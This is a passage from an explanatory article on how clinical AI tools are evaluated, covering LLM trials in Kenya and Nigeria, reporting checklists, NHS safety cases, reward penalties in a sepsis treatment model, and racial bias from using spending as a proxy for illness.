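| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The first three rows come from 2,000 visits whose notes the expert panel rated, and all three improvements are clear. The results in the last two rows are compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or some harm.

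Officers with AI Consult also did no better on some narrower process measures: prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure and recognising malnutrition in children. Several of these patient groups were small, but the results make it harder to assume that better notes meant better care in every area.

Agweyu and colleagues also had the panel examine 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Refusals are too few to account for that figure, so the experts must often have objected when an officer followed only part of the advice. Much of the tool's possible benefit was probably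 lost because officers often did not follow its advice in full.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The raw odds ratio was 1.08, slightly unfavourable to the tool, but adjustment changed it to 0.77, which favours the tool. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had eight more failures than the group without it.

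A reversal like this can happen when one group has more of its patients in places where failures are common. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

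Patients do better with AI at each clinic, but the AI group looks worse overall because three-quarters of its patients attend the clinic where more treatments fail. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The real trial had the same kind of imbalance. Its statistician randomised 103 officers, which spreads patients across clinics less evenly than randomising thousands of individual patients would. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The statistical model adjusted for clinic and individual officer, so if clinics like Zimmerman had more failures for other reasons, the adjusted result would look better for AI Consult than the raw one. A few officers with unusually many failures could have had a similar effect. Agweyu and colleagues did not publish failures by clinic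 or explain the reversal, so this account is an inference.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, because the researchers used it for their main analysis and it compares like with like. They also estimated that the results favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but some of this agreement comes from their model, which pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics. AI Consult may have prevented some treatment failures, but the trial could not establish whether it did.

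The trial's summary describes the tool as safe, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial could not detect rare, severe harm. The trial also had no non-inferiority margin, unlike MASAI.

### What a reader of the notes cannot see

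One explanation for the Kenyan results is that care improved but the trial was too small to detect the benefit. Another is that the notes improved more than the care did. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, offers evidence on the second explanation. The study, in Kano, Nigeria, compared the judgement of doctors who read the notes with that of doctors who had met the patient.

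A community health worker examined each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving comments from an LLM. A physician then examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, the physician rated the two plans without being told which was revised. The ratings come from patients seen after the team fixed a fault that had always put the original plan first.

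Health workers said the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, but the revised plans had errors only 0.9 percentage points less often. The standard error implies a range from about four points better to two points worse. Revised plans left out slightly fewer medicines and care instructions, but included a slightly larger number of useless tests.

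Three academic physicians also reviewed the notes of 59 of the patients. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined these patients found a drop of only four points, which could be due to chance. These patients were not typical, because the researchers picked cases where the treating physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a big difference between the two plans.

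The academics may still have been right. Most of the disagreement seemed to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM prompted more treatment. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better. But the treating physicians had spoken to the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work. The study cannot show who was right, because no patient received the health workers' plans.

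Laboratory tests gave a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. After the LLM's comments, health workers removed 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative and one was positive. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, which found one new case of each. The accuracy of treatment for these three conditions did not measurably change. For the positive malaria test that was removed, the LLM had advised confirming a positive result before treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

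A doctor who reads a note afterwards knows only what the clinician wrote down. Suppose a child with a cough is struggling to breathe. A physician in the room could see this at once, but a hurried clinician misses it, records a mild cough, diagnoses a cold and recommends fluids. The note is consistent and sensible, so a reviewer would probably give it a good mark. An LLM that reads the same note would also miss the problem, because nothing in the text suggests one.

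The opposite mistake is also possible. In Kenya, officers could copy parts of AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, and by the end of the 2025 study the median note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Some of the extra text surely reflects more careful questioning and examination. But a reviewer cannot tell whether a longer note records a more thorough examination or just describes the same one in more detail, and may be grading sentences that the LLM wrote. The reviewer also cannot learn from the note whether the patient bought the medicine, took it or recovered.

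In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the missing information mattered by giving the LLM the physician's description of each patient's symptoms and signs instead of the health worker's. Its suggestions about tests moved only modestly closer to what the physician had done, so both poor notes and the LLM's own judgement are part of the explanation. The team used GPT-5 to count how many of the LLM's original recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and the share was 53%. Among the recommendations that health workers followed, it was 58%, so their supervision filtered out little of the less helpful advice.

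### How many patients an outcome trial needs

Supporters of earlier deployment reply that outcome trials ask for more than most clinics can provide. The standard formula for the number of patients in each arm of a trial is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the event rates without and with the system. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%:

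n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025 ≈ 10,800 patients per arm

Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which by the same formula needs only about 2,300 per arm. Few people would expect a pop-up message to prevent half of treatment failures, so the trial was likely to miss a smaller, more realistic benefit.

Clustering further raises the number of patients required. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of 90 officers. The Kenyan team allowed for this by multiplying the number by 1.5. For the smaller effect, this gives 16,200 patients per arm, or about 180 officers at 90 patients each.

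Continuing the trial for longer with the same officers would not have been enough. The multiplier increases with the number of patients each officer sees:

multiplier = 1 + (patients per officer − 1) × correlation

A multiplier of 1.5 at 90 patients per officer implies a correlation of about 0.0056. With that correlation, data from 52 officers can be worth at most about 9,300 independent patients, however many people each officer treats. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would therefore have required more officers, and probably other clinic networks.

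Hospitalisation and death are rarer still, together affecting about 0.37% of the control group. Detecting a reduction of a quarter would take about 59,000 patients per arm, before adjusting for clustering. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Much of primary care also deals with illnesses that go away without treatment. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, argues in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore barely change outcomes. And some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. His heart was beating fast, so AI Consult prompted her to check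 it, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. If she had sent the boy home, he might not have counted as a treatment failure two weeks later.

A small benefit can still be worth having. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be 2,000 fewer failures, although the uncertainty ranges from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. The LLM cost four cents per patient and showed no sign of harm, so a manager could reasonably keep using it. The same reasoning would have been much weaker for CAD, which was expensive and led to extra biopsies.

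The complaint that trials are slow is less convincing here. Recruitment took 12 weeks and follow-up another two, though the results did not appear until the following year. By then GPT-4o was an old model, and Agweyu and colleagues expected newer versions to reason better. But a better model would not necessarily change how often officers act on its advice, and in the trial they fully followed fewer than one in five red alerts.

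Outcome measures also have weaknesses. In the 2025 study, patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if the officer had given them an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%). Some patients may have been happy to leave with an antibiotic. A system tuned to reduce visits to other providers could therefore learn to recommend drugs that patients do not need. The Kenyan trial reduced this risk by having physicians count inappropriate prescriptions as failures too, but this made the outcome depend on expert judgement again.

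The Nigerian study's design offers a cheaper check when a full outcome trial is not feasible. In four months, the study gave 660 patients an independent examination and a few laboratory tests, which revealed a weakness that a review of notes had missed. This check cannot show that anyone recovered sooner, but a system that fails it is a poor candidate for a trial with 30,000 patients.

### Reporting standards for trials and early studies

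Two checklists set out what researchers should disclose when they evaluate these systems on patients. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the general checklist for reports of randomised trials. Researchers using it should state which version of the system they used, how they selected its input data and how they handled poor or missing data. They should also describe the skills users needed, how the system's output contributed to clinical decisions, and any analysis of its errors.

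Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI. They reported which release of GPT-4o they used and its settings, published the model's full instructions, and disclosed that a configuration error had briefly given some officers in the control group access to AI Consult. Another team can use these details to judge whether a newer version is similar enough for the results to apply.

DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the earlier stage, when a few clinicians first use a system on real patients. Under it, studies should report more about the people and the setting: who the users were, how easy they found the system, how their use changed with practice, how often they agreed with it, what errors occurred, and what the developers changed during the study. Penda's first month with AI Consult shows why such details matter. Staff watching officers at work found that replies arrived too late to be useful, a problem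 that testing had not revealed. Engineers then rebuilt the software to answer in under three seconds on average. A trial that began before that repair would have tested a tool that many officers could not use properly.

Both checklists cover what researchers report, but neither requires a particular outcome. A trial can fully comply with CONSORT-AI even if its main outcome is the quality of the notes.

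## The case for a documented safety argument covering the whole clinical pathway

Safety engineers want accurate systems and good trials, but do not think these are enough. A trial measures the average result for the patients who took part, and that average can improve while a few patients come to serious harm. The Kenyan trial was too small to detect such harm. Safety engineers try to work out beforehand how a system could harm a patient, and then look for evidence that something would prevent it.

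In their view, harm usually comes from software, staff and working routines in combination, so testing the software alone will miss much of it. This later happened with QRISK2, the heart-risk model that did well against NICE Framingham. From 2009 to 2016, software from the supplier TPP mapped some medical codes wrongly when it ran QRISK2, so patients received incorrect risk scores. The fault affected at least 260,000 people, and Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) list it among historical failures of health IT in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. A validation study that supplied the model with correct inputs would not have found the fault.

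The nuclear industry first used safety cases, and the British petrochemical, military and railway sectors followed, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a 2022 study protocol. A compliance-based approach treats a product as safe if its makers followed the right technical standards. The argument in a safety case is usually risk-based instead, so its writers must show that they understand the relevant risks and have dealt with each one well enough.

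### Building a safety case for a prostate cancer system

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) applies the safety case method to Paige Prostate Suite, which three NHS trusts were trying out. Two of the paper's seven authors had worked for Paige, the company that makes the software.

The software analyses scanned slides of prostate biopsies and labels each one as suspicious for cancer or not. On a suspicious slide, it circles the single spot most likely to contain cancer. It also offers a tissue map that fades out tissue it classifies as benign, and it proposes a Gleason score, a grade of how aggressive the cancer looks, which influences treatment. Pathologists see these results only after they click a button, and they make the final diagnosis.

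The product already had regulatory approval in Britain. But each of the three trusts connected it to its own computer systems differently, and a regulator cannot foresee every arrangement.

The team mapped the workflow from the biopsy to the pathologist's report, including the messages between computers. One hospital did not want Paige's system to have direct access to patients' identities, so its software removes the identifying details before sending a slide and matches the result to the patient afterwards. This protects privacy, but a result could be matched to the wrong patient.

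To list the hazards, a group with clinical, machine learning and safety expertise then went through the map using a technique called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which has five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. At each point they asked what would happen if information were missing, unwanted, late and so on. Under "omission" they identified a missed cancer, and under "commission" a false alarm. They applied the same words to the hospital's computer connections to find technical causes, such as the mismatch between slide and patient. In Nairobi, asking about late information might have alerted Penda's engineers to the slow replies that its staff discovered only by watching clinical officers at work.

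The group rated each hazard on three levels of likelihood and four levels of severity, from negligible to significant (death or permanent harm). It then used a grid to convert each pair of ratings into an overall risk.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide with cancer labelled as clear | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Benign slide labelled as suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
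| Slide correctly flagged, but the circle is on benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Tissue map leaves out part of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Tissue map includes benign tissue as well as the cancer | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Tissue map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Result arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

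The severity ratings describe what would happen to the patient. A late result is a serious software fault, but the pathologist can read the slide without it. The danger of missing a cancer on one slide is also reduced because each patient has several biopsies and, at the hospital the team described, each sample fills two slides.

Under the team's rules, a minor risk needs no further action, a moderate risk needs either more controls or a justification that the benefits outweigh it, and a major risk needs more controls. The team rated none of the eight hazards as major and judged them all acceptable.

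Each cause of a hazard leads to a safety requirement, a condition that the software, staff or hospital must meet. For the mismatch between patients and results, the requirement is in effect that a pathologist who opens a patient's record sees only results from that patient's tissue. The hospital's IT specialists met it by generating a unique link for each patient. This control did not lead Jia and colleagues to lower the risk rating for missed cancers or false alarms, because it only offset a danger introduced by removing the patients' identities.

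The safety argument starts from the broad claim that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deploying the diagnostic AI there. The writers split this into a claim about each group of hazards, then into claims about each cause of those hazards, until every claim is narrow enough for a test result or a training record to support it. They draw the argument as a tree so that readers can follow any branch from the broad claim to the evidence.

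In the published Paige safety case, all five claims at the bottom of the argument tree carry a symbol meaning "to be developed", because the evidence for them was to come from the local safety teams and the wider evaluation. A reader can therefore check the structure of the argument but cannot yet tell whether the controls work.

### One hazard from cause to control

The team traced the misplaced circle in more detail than any other hazard. The model correctly labels a slide as cancerous but circles the wrong spot. The pathologist looks inside the circle, sees benign tissue, and may conclude that the whole slide is benign. The model's result would still be a success in a count of correctly labelled slides.

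In an earlier study that used old slides, one pathologist correctly identified a cancer, then saw Paige's circle on benign tissue and changed the diagnosis to benign. The version of the software in that study had no tissue map.

Engineers lay out such a hazard in a "bow tie" diagram. The hazard is the knot, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left make the hazard less likely, and those on the right limit its consequences. For the misplaced circle, the control on the left is Paige's testing and validation of the model. The controls on the right are the tissue map, which shows every suspicious area; training that warns pathologists against looking at one spot only; and instructions that leave the final decision to them.

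The hazard came up again during the hospital deployment. On one patient's slide, the circle was on benign tissue near an area of cancer 0.6 mm across. The tissue map showed the cancer, along with some benign areas. Other samples from the patient also contained cancer, so the diagnosis did not depend on this slide.

The team rated the severity as negligible based on this experience. That rating seems low for a hazard that had once led a pathologist to reverse a correct diagnosis. The tissue map is a sensible remedy, but nobody compared pathologists' errors with and without it, and the observation period was short. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to raise the rating if pathologists gradually stopped searching the rest of the slide.

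The tissue map that Paige added as a remedy also introduced three of the eight hazards in the table, all of them errors in the map. A hospital that adopts a new control has to look for new hazards, which is why engineers expect to repeat the analysis.

### AMLAS and the NHS supplement

For seven of the eight Paige hazards, the list of controls includes testing and validation of the model, so a lot depends on this one control. A method from the University of York called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) sets out what should support it. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the scope and the safety requirements, through the data and the model, to deployment. Developers produce specified documents at each stage and fit them into template arguments, which together form a safety case for the machine learning component.

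Before the first stage, developers need a list of hazards for the whole clinical system, because they cannot tell which of a model's errors matter until they know how clinicians will use the model. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) says that engineers are unlikely to get this list right alone. It recommends that clinicians help describe the care pathway, set the requirements, judge whether the data are suitable, and test the finished system in practice. Some requirements should address human behaviour, including the tendency towards automation bias.

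The supplement also warns against treating high performance as safe performance, since a model with a high overall score can still miss rare forms of a disease. Developers should therefore justify each measure they choose by its importance for patients. Jia and colleagues give the example of Gleason grading, where mistaking pattern 3 for pattern 4 may do more harm than mistaking 4 for 5, but weighted kappa, the commonly reported score, may not reflect this difference.

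Training data need the same scrutiny. *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) examines a system that predicts whether people with type 2 diabetes are at high risk of high blood pressure. The dataset, from Bradford, had more than 42,000 rows, one per visit, but most types of measurement were missing over half their values. Developers normally fill such gaps with estimates, using whichever method gives the best accuracy. The York team also asked how each gap could harm a patient, since the estimates can themselves introduce bias. A false negative could leave someone untreated and at risk of a stroke, while a false positive could lead to unnecessary drugs with side effects.

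They also pointed out that no estimate can make up for groups of patients who are missing from the records altogether. NHS Digital similarly notes that developers may wrongly assume a hospital's own records are free of bias because the system will run in that hospital.

### Hazardous decisions by the AI Clinician and by doctors

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used AMLAS to change how a model learns. Their system, the AI Clinician, does not diagnose sepsis but recommends treatment for it in intensive care, suggesting doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Like the heparin system, it learned from old records by reinforcement learning, but its reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission, which is closer to what patients care about.

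Even a good reward of this kind comes only at the end and gives little information about whether any single dose was dangerous. The team therefore used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous decisions, which cover giving too little or too much of each treatment. They then counted how often each situation arose in 984,269 recorded decision points, and how often doctors made the hazardous choice.

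| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition arose | Times doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Adequate blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

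Overall, doctors made at least one of these decisions at 21,489 points, or 21.8 per 1,000. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079 points, or 20.4 per 1,000. It did better than doctors in three of the four situations. In the third row of the table, the difference was not statistically significant.

Festor and colleagues then changed the reward by subtracting 30 points whenever a decision in the training records matched one of the four descriptions. They had found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to alter the recommendations. The retrained system made hazardous recommendations at 18,929 decision points, or 19.2 per 1,000, which was 12% fewer than the doctors and about 6% fewer than the original system. It recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, probably to treat low blood pressure that would otherwise have gone uncorrected.

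The experiment shows that developers can turn a clinical hazard into a number that a learning algorithm responds to. It is much weaker evidence that patients would be safer, because the team did not estimate what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions, and the counts come from the records used for training. The team also scored the retrained system on the same four decisions that the new reward had penalised, so some improvement was to be expected.

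The comparison with doctors is also hard to interpret, because the definition of a dangerous mistake probably includes many reasonable decisions. By that definition, doctors made a dangerous mistake in more than half of all cases of low blood pressure, and intensive care would be in a very bad state if that were true. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill, and may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. Some of the other untreated patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the researchers had tried to exclude them. Doctors also sometimes keep blood pressure high deliberately, for example after certain kinds of bleeding around the brain.

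The penalty discourages hazardous recommendations but does not forbid them, and nearly 19,000 remained. A separate rule could block them, but it would also block the right treatment for patients who are exceptions. The rule would also need cut-offs for low and high blood pressure, and there are no agreed ones.

Festor and colleagues concluded that they had improved safety without significantly compromising performance. They used the old records to estimate the reward each way of treating patients would earn. The median was 0 for the doctors, 99.5 for the original system and 90 for the retrained one. Part of the fall from 99.5 to 90 reflects the new penalties, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the change would have caused any deaths. The researchers describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient, and they did not intend this version for use on patients.

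### The NHS standards and compliance with them

In England, safety cases are part of official policy for health software generally. Of the two standards first introduced in 2009, DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Each requires a documented process for managing clinical risk and a clinical safety case report that presents the results. A manufacturer can use one report for all its customers, but every hospital has to write its own because staff, patients and computer systems differ between hospitals.

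A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, oversees the process. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's work may include running hazard workshops, judging whether the evidence shows that controls have dealt with the risks, and reviewing the hazard log, the running record of hazards and controls.

Official accounts differ on how binding the standards are. NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. But NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) explains that health bodies currently have only the weaker duty to "have regard to" them. Parliament has since amended the Act so that future versions of the standards can require compliance, including from IT suppliers. A public consultation on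 revising both standards closed in September 2026. Focus groups held beforehand wanted to keep the standards mandatory, but said that they did not deal adequately with AI and that the enforcement mechanisms were too weak.

Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. The 178 that reported how many digital health technologies they used had 14,747 deployments in total. Where organisations also gave details of their safety documents, only 17.3% of deployments (1,612 of 9,292) had both safety case reports, and 70.1% (5,982 of 8,536) had neither. In the median hospital trust, about a quarter of the technologies had both.

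The audit covers every kind of health software, so it cannot show how diagnostic AI compares with the rest. Organisations also differed in what they counted, with some trusts reporting three technologies and others more than 1,000. A product with a missing document is not necessarily dangerous, and some of these systems had run for years without a known incident. Oskrochi and colleagues argue that software faults can stay hidden for years, as the one affecting QRISK2 did for seven.

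Staffing is probably part of the explanation. In August 2026, BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reported a follow-up analysis by the same researchers, which found that NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. This probably overstated the time available, because most officers had other duties. The audit had found an average of 107 technologies per trust, so each full-time post would have to cover about 80. It is hard to imagine trusts doing a hazard analysis like the one for Paige, which needed several specialists, for that many products.

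Some organisations do manage it. Thirteen reported both documents for everything they used, and the largest trust among them had 50 technologies.

### Objections to safety cases

A hospital has usually decided that it wants a system before it writes the safety case, and a manufacturer always wants to sell it, so both have reason to look for evidence that the system is safe. Oskrochi and colleagues describe organisations that lightly edited a template or copied another organisation's safety case without adapting it to their own circumstances. The current standards do not define what makes a safety case good, and nobody audits the quality of safety cases. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, but they may have to tell senior managers that a popular project is not ready.

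Jia and colleagues reply that writing the argument down lets other people challenge it. General confidence in a product gives critics nothing specific to dispute, whereas the Paige case shows which claims still lack evidence. This is a good answer as long as someone independent reads the document. Oskrochi and colleagues want manufacturers' reports to go into a central database, preferably a public one, and an outside body to hold hospitals to account.

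The likelihood ratings are another weak point. Jia and colleagues had no data on how often each Paige hazard occurred, so they relied on their experience with the system. They rated the likelihood of a missed cancer as low. If they had rated it as medium, the risk would have been major on their grid, and they could not have accepted it without further controls. The same is true of false alarms. The team defined "low" as unlikely, rare or remote, and "medium" as something that can happen but not frequently. "Medium" would have been at least as natural a choice for false alarms, because the team had seen one on a slide at the hospital and knew that Paige had designed the software to tolerate them in order to miss fewer cancers.

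The team paired the likelihood of an error on one slide with the severity of a wrong diagnosis for the whole patient, which is a cautious choice. The false alarm they saw did not lead to a wrong diagnosis. Still, a reader cannot tell from the grid how much risk remains.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues accept that nobody can accurately calculate the likelihood of a wrong prediction, either overall or for an individual patient. They propose reducing the risk as far as possible at every stage, from the selection of training data to the explanation that the clinician sees. On this view, the ratings mainly help a team decide what to work on first. That is reasonable for setting priorities, but a hospital also needs some idea of how much risk remains to decide whether to switch the system on.

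Safety cases also depend on clinicians more than their advocates' criticism of supervision might suggest. The Paige safety case lists the instruction that pathologists make the final decision as a control for seven of its eight hazards. Jia and colleagues did not measure how well pathologists perform this role, and they warn that repeated agreement with the software could make them less careful. But the safety case states this reliance explicitly, so researchers have a definite claim to test.

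The most serious gap is the lack of evidence that safety cases prevent harm. The Paige team did not compare patients' results with and without the safety analysis, and the AI Clinician was never used to treat patients. NHS England credits its standards with helping to identify and reduce clinical risks over 15 years, but gives no figures. The best available support is that four of the eight hazards the Paige team identified occurred in real cases during the deployment, though this does not show how many hazards the team overlooked.

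Engineers can fairly argue that the harms they most want to prevent are too rare for an ordinary trial to measure. A cheaper study may be possible in England, where some organisations have safety documents for all their software and others have none. Researchers could compare the number of patients harmed by software faults in each group. They would have to account for the likelihood that well-run hospitals are better at both paperwork and care, and that hospitals with good safety officers notice and report more incidents.

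## Whether cost can be part of a diagnostic system's target

Hospitals and insurers buy diagnostic systems partly to save money or work. The MASAI trial's design allowed for somewhat more interval cancers in exchange for far less reading by radiologists. Every scan takes up staff and equipment that another patient could have used, so a system that ignored cost altogether could also do harm.

Whether cost can be part of a diagnostic system's target depends largely on how it is used. Developers can use spending as a proxy for illness, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. They can weigh money against health, for example by having the system recommend an expensive test only above a certain risk. Or a hospital can set a spending limit and use the system to do as much as possible for patients within it.

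### Spending as a proxy for illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The algorithm allocated extra care rather than diagnosing patients, but the study shows in unusual detail what can go wrong when developers use spending as a measure of illness.

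The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, and was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The researchers had its scores for 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

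The algorithm treated Black and white patients almost equally when judged by cost, the outcome it was trained to predict. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Someone who checked only the accuracy of its cost predictions would have approved it.

Obermeyer and colleagues then found that, at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

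The two results fit together because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the cause, an algorithm that predicts spending accurately has to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient. More data or a better model would have reproduced this gap more precisely.

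To measure the effect on access, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure comes from a simulation that only replaced white patients with Black patients, so sicker white patients below the cut-off stayed out. The simulation also used illnesses that the hospital actually recorded that year, which no algorithm could have known in advance. The figure measures the size of the gap well, but a hospital that switched to a health-based algorithm should expect a smaller change.

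### The relabelling experiment

Obermeyer and colleagues also tested the more practical correction. They trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, again without race, and changed only the label. One model predicted total spending, another predicted avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, in the third of the data that the team held back from training.

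| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, and none did badly on the others. A developer comparing the first three columns could reasonably have picked any of the models, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

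Some kinds of spending are much better proxies for illness than others. The middle row is also in dollars, yet most of the gap had closed. Black patients' spending was more concentrated in emergency visits and dialysis, and less in surgery and specialist appointments. An emergency visit is more closely tied to illness than an appointment that depends on having a referral and the time to attend.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that kept predicted cost but combined it with predicted health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

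The experiments concern who would get a place in the programme, so they do not show that any patient recovered better. They are relevant to the argument from supervision, because doctors made many of the enrolment decisions. The doctors could have corrected the algorithm, but they mostly followed its ranking. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If it had enrolled people at random within each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

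A diagnostic system that used spending as its label would have the same fault, and other records that depend on access to care can be similarly distorted. The usual accuracy checks will not reveal this fault, because they compare predictions with the faulty label.

### Weighing a false alarm against a missed case

Money can also affect a diagnosis even when the label is sound and the predicted risk is correct, because someone still has to choose the risk threshold for a diagnosis. The standard method compares the cost of a false positive with the cost of a false negative.

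Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of having a disease. C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, here testing someone who turns out to be healthy. C_FN is the cost of a missed case, here failing to test someone who is ill. If the doctor orders the test, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the test is wasted only on a healthy patient. If she does not, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Testing is the better choice when:

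p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

"Cost" here can mean pain, lost years of life, money or a mixture, as long as missed cases and false alarms are measured on the same scale. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two costs. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

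Now suppose that an insurer sets the threshold and counts only its own money. A false alarm still costs it the price of the test. A missed case costs it the later, more expensive treatment, but the insurer does not count the patient's pain, disability or early death, and an early death may even save it money. If a missed case costs the insurer only nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold becomes 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

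The effect can be very large for patients whose risk lies between the two thresholds. In an invented example, 1,000 patients each have a 5% risk, so 50 of them have the disease, and one false alarm has a cost of 1.

| | Threshold of 1% | Threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 1,000 | 0 |
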